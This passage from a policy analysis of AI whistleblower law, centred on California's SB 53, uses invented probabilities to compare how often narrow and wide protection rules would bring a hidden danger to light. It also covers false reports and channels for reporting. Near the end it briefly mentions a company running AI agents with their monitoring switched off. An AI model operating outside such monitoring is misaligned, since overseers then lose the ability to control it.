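An example with invented numbers can show what would have to be true for wider protection to matter. Suppose that 5 covered employees, 20 engineers and 10 contractors come across evidence of a danger that breaks no law. Anyone who recognises the danger reports it with probability 0.1 if the law protects them and 0.02 if it doesn't. Each person's overall chance of sending a report is their chance of recognising the danger multiplied by their chance of reporting it once they do.

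| Group | People | Chance of recognising the danger | Chance each person reports, with protection | Chance each person reports, without protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered employees | 5 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.016 |
| Engineers | 20 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.006 |
| Contractors | 10 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.004 |

If everyone acts independently, the chance of at least one report is again 1 minus the chance that everyone stays silent:

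Narrow rule: 1 − (0.92^5 × 0.994^20 × 0.996^10) = 1 − (0.659 × 0.887 × 0.961) ≈ 44%

Wide rule: 1 − (0.92^5 × 0.97^20 × 0.98^10) = 1 − (0.659 × 0.544 × 0.817) ≈ 71%

Each covered employee is still far more likely to report than anyone else, but the wide rule helps because there are six times as many other people. Most of the gain comes from the engineers. If the law protected engineers but not contractors, the figure would be 66 percent.

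The rules differ more when the safety team never sees the evidence, for example because the danger lies in how engineers configured a server. Without the covered employees, the calculation becomes:

Narrow rule: 1 − (0.887 × 0.961) ≈ 15%

Wide rule: 1 − (0.544 × 0.817) ≈ 56%

When a practice breaks SB 53, such as skipping a promised test, California already protects the engineers. Extending protection to contractors would therefore raise the chance of a report only from 66 to 71 percent.

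### What could go wrong with this calculation?

People who hear the same explanation, as OpenAI's staff did after the 2023 breach, rarely judge the evidence independently. Suppose that within each group either everyone recognises the danger or nobody does, with the same probabilities as before. The narrow rule then leads to a report in 42 percent of cases and the wide rule in 57 percent, so the gain from the wide rule falls from 27 percentage points to 15. If a single explanation persuaded all 35 people that there was no danger, neither rule would lead to a report.

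The example also assumes that protection makes people five times as likely to report. Nobody seems to have measured this effect at AI companies, and research on other industries suggests that it depends on how heavily the law punishes retaliation. If protection only doubled the engineers' and contractors' likelihood of reporting, from 2 to 4 percent, the wide rule would reach 52 percent. If they didn't know about their new rights, or didn't trust them, the wide rule would do no better than the narrow one. So extending protection without telling people about it, or without raising the fine for retaliation, might achieve little.

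False reports could make the wide rule worse than the narrow one. Suppose that investigators can check every report under the narrow rule, but under the wide rule they receive so many that they can check only a quarter, chosen at random. The chance that they check at least one true report about the danger is then 26 percent, compared with 44 percent under the narrow rule. In this example, the wide rule is better only if investigators can check at least about half of all reports.

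Investigators could choose which reports to check by who sent them, rather than at random. If they checked every report from a covered employee and a quarter of the others, the wide rule would produce a checked report 46 percent of the time, slightly more often than the narrow rule. This would remove the main reason for punishing the other senders, but it would still require staff who understood AI well enough to sort the reports.

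### Wide protection for regulators, narrower for the public

Lawmakers could set different rules for different kinds of report, protecting any insider who reports in confidence to a regulator but protecting people who go public only in certain circumstances. The EU directive works this way. It protects people who report directly to an authority, but it generally protects people who tell the press only if an earlier report to an authority brought no suitable action within a set time (usually three months), if the public faces an imminent danger, or if an authority would be likely to punish them, hide evidence or do nothing.

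Gitau and colleagues propose similar conditions for the federal bill and would exclude classified information. These conditions would address much of the trade secrets argument, because most people would lose protection if they published a secret without first giving an authority time to act. They would also help keep dangerous information private, such as a phrase that defeats a model's safeguards.

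One of the proposed conditions could undermine this arrangement in California. It would protect someone who goes public because they reasonably believe that reporting to the authorities would be futile. The attorney general has no clear mandate to act on dangers that break no law, so an employee could claim this protection for going public about almost any of them. The state could avoid this by requiring an agency to investigate reports of such dangers and reply by a deadline. Employees would then have less reason to go to the press, and companies would have a stronger case against those who did so before going to the agency.

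### A right to ask someone qualified

Lawmakers could also let everyone report to a specialist who decides which warnings to pass on. SB 53 already does part of this. According to the text published by FindLaw, covered employees can report a danger to a covered colleague who can investigate it, or use a large developer's anonymous channel. Extending both rights to engineers and contractors would require few changes to the law, but companies would need more staff to read the reports.

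In the worked example, suppose covered employees still report directly to the state, while reports from everyone else go through one reviewer, who recognises this danger 80 percent of the time. At least one engineer or contractor reports it in 55.6 percent of cases, so the chance that the state hears of it is:

1 − 0.659 × (1 − 0.556 × 0.8) ≈ 63%

This is 8 points lower than under the wide rule, but the state would receive far fewer false alarms if the reviewer was good at rejecting them. A channel open to more people would also make safety staff harder to identify, since an anonymous report could have come from any of 35 people instead of five.

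The arrangement depends heavily on the reviewer. A reviewer who works for the company may share its assumptions or fear its managers. If the reviewer rejected every warning, the chance that the state heard of the danger would fall to 34 percent, lower than under SB 53 as it stands. Employees would therefore need the right to go to the attorney general if the reviewer did nothing within, say, 30 days.

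An outside reviewer would be more independent but would know less about the company. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without sharing confidential information. An engineer could ask whether it is normal to run agents with their monitoring switched off, and learn that it isn't. But the expert couldn't confirm that the company was doing this without seeing its logs. The Initiative has suggested legal protection for people who consult an advisory service before reporting. Korbak's account of his dismissal suggests why staff might want this protection.
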